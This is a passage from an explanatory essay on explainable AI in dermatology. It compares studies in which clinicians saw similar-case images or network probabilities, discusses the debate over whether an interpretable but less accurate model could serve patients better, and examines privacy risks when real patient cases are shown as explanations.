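In Tschandl's 2019 study, choosing a diagnosis by a vote among similar images was about as accurate as using the network's own predictions. The similar images probably contained the information doctors needed, but doctors had to work out the diagnosis from them, while the network's probabilities gave it directly.

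The probabilities could also mislead doctors. In a further test with 155 participants, Tschandl and colleagues altered them to favour a random wrong diagnosis whenever the network had been right. The median gain of 9.5 points became a loss of 6.3, and even the experts did worse. The team did not run this test with similar images, so the trial doesn't show whether those images would have protected doctors from a faulty network.

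A smaller study, *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023), had a much better result. It tested one experienced dermatologist and eight trainees at a Zurich hospital. Each diagnosed 100 lesions alone. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same lesions again, this time seeing the six most similar images for each lesion, labelled with their diagnoses. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. The doctors corrected 224 of their mistakes and changed only 20 right answers to wrong ones. Missed melanomas fell from 21 of 64 to 14, and wrong diagnoses of melanoma fell from 171 to 81.

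However, a majority vote of the six images was right 89.2% of the time, and seven of the nine clinicians would have done better by copying it. The display marked each image's diagnosis with a coloured border, so the clinicians could easily count the votes. The images may therefore have worked mainly as another way to present a prediction, which might explain why they helped here and not in the larger trial. Retrieval was probably also easier than it would be in a clinic, because the test and stored images came from the same public collection.

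Neither study compared similar cases with probabilities from a current network. Such a trial would not be hard to set up. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* recruited 41 readers with a single email to users of an online training platform, sorted them by experience, and gave them batches of ten images from a public test set. A similar trial could compare readers who see probabilities, similar cases or both, and include some wrong predictions to measure over-reliance.

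### Could a less accurate model be better for patients?

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) argues that an interpretable model could help patients more than a more accurate black box if doctors use it better. It points out that a diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor understands it, believes it and acts on it. Experts often reject advice from algorithms, especially after seeing one make a mistake or when they find the algorithm opaque.

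This could outweigh a loss of accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors are right 75% of the time on their own, a black box 90% of the time and an interpretable model 87%. If doctors follow the black box for half of their patients and rely on themselves for the rest, they are right 82.5% of the time. If they instead follow the interpretable model for four-fifths of their patients, they are right 84.6% of the time. They would have to follow it for more than 62.5% of patients to be right more often than with the black box.

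The philosopher Alex John London disagrees. He argues that less accurate models put patients at risk, and that preferring simple ones without proof of a compensating benefit is a "lethal prejudice". Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century before they knew how it worked. He thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows why. In a citizens' jury study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, participants were less likely to favor interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

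Hatherley and colleagues reply that the comparison with aspirin only rules out a complete ban on black boxes and doesn't show that accuracy should always come first. They add that if Rudin is right about the trade-off, interpretable models may be nearly as accurate anyway.

Doctors can trust a drug they don't understand, as in the aspirin example, because trials have measured what it does to patients. A similar trial could settle the dispute by randomly assigning clinics to an interpretable model or a more accurate black box, then counting missed cancers, unnecessary operations and deaths. Test-set accuracy and doctors' ratings of how much they trust a model cannot replace such a trial.

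For similar cases, the evidence so far gives the argument little support. The argument depends on doctors making more use of a model they can inspect, but in the largest trial they gradually came to ignore the similar images and readily followed the black box's probabilities. That trial compared two displays from one network, though, and a generalized additive model or a short list of rules might fare better.

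### When the similar case is a real patient

A hospital that explains a diagnosis with similar cases shows one patient's records to someone dealing with a different patient. Removing names may not keep patients anonymous, because a photograph can include a face or a tattoo, and a rare disease together with an age and a date may identify someone in a small town. A bank has the same problem if it explains a loan refusal by showing the applicant the finances of someone who defaulted. Outsiders who can submit their own cases could also retrieve many stored records by slightly changing each query.

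The simplest remedy is to retrieve only cases that people have agreed to share, or cases from public collections, as in the Zurich study. But this leaves fewer cases to search, and k-NN loses accuracy when the store is small. A hospital can instead let only its own doctors see the cases, although patients then can't check the explanation. For data in tables, a bank could replace exact values with ranges, such as "aged 40 to 50", if the ranges are narrow enough to show why the cases are similar.

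Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso proposed another remedy for images in *Privacy-Preserving Generative Adversarial Network for Case-Based Explainability in Medical Image Analysis* (2021). A network alters the retrieved image so that it keeps the signs of disease but no longer identifies the patient. The doctor then sees an artificial image instead of the case that the classifier used. If the network also changed a medically important detail, she could not tell without looking at the original.
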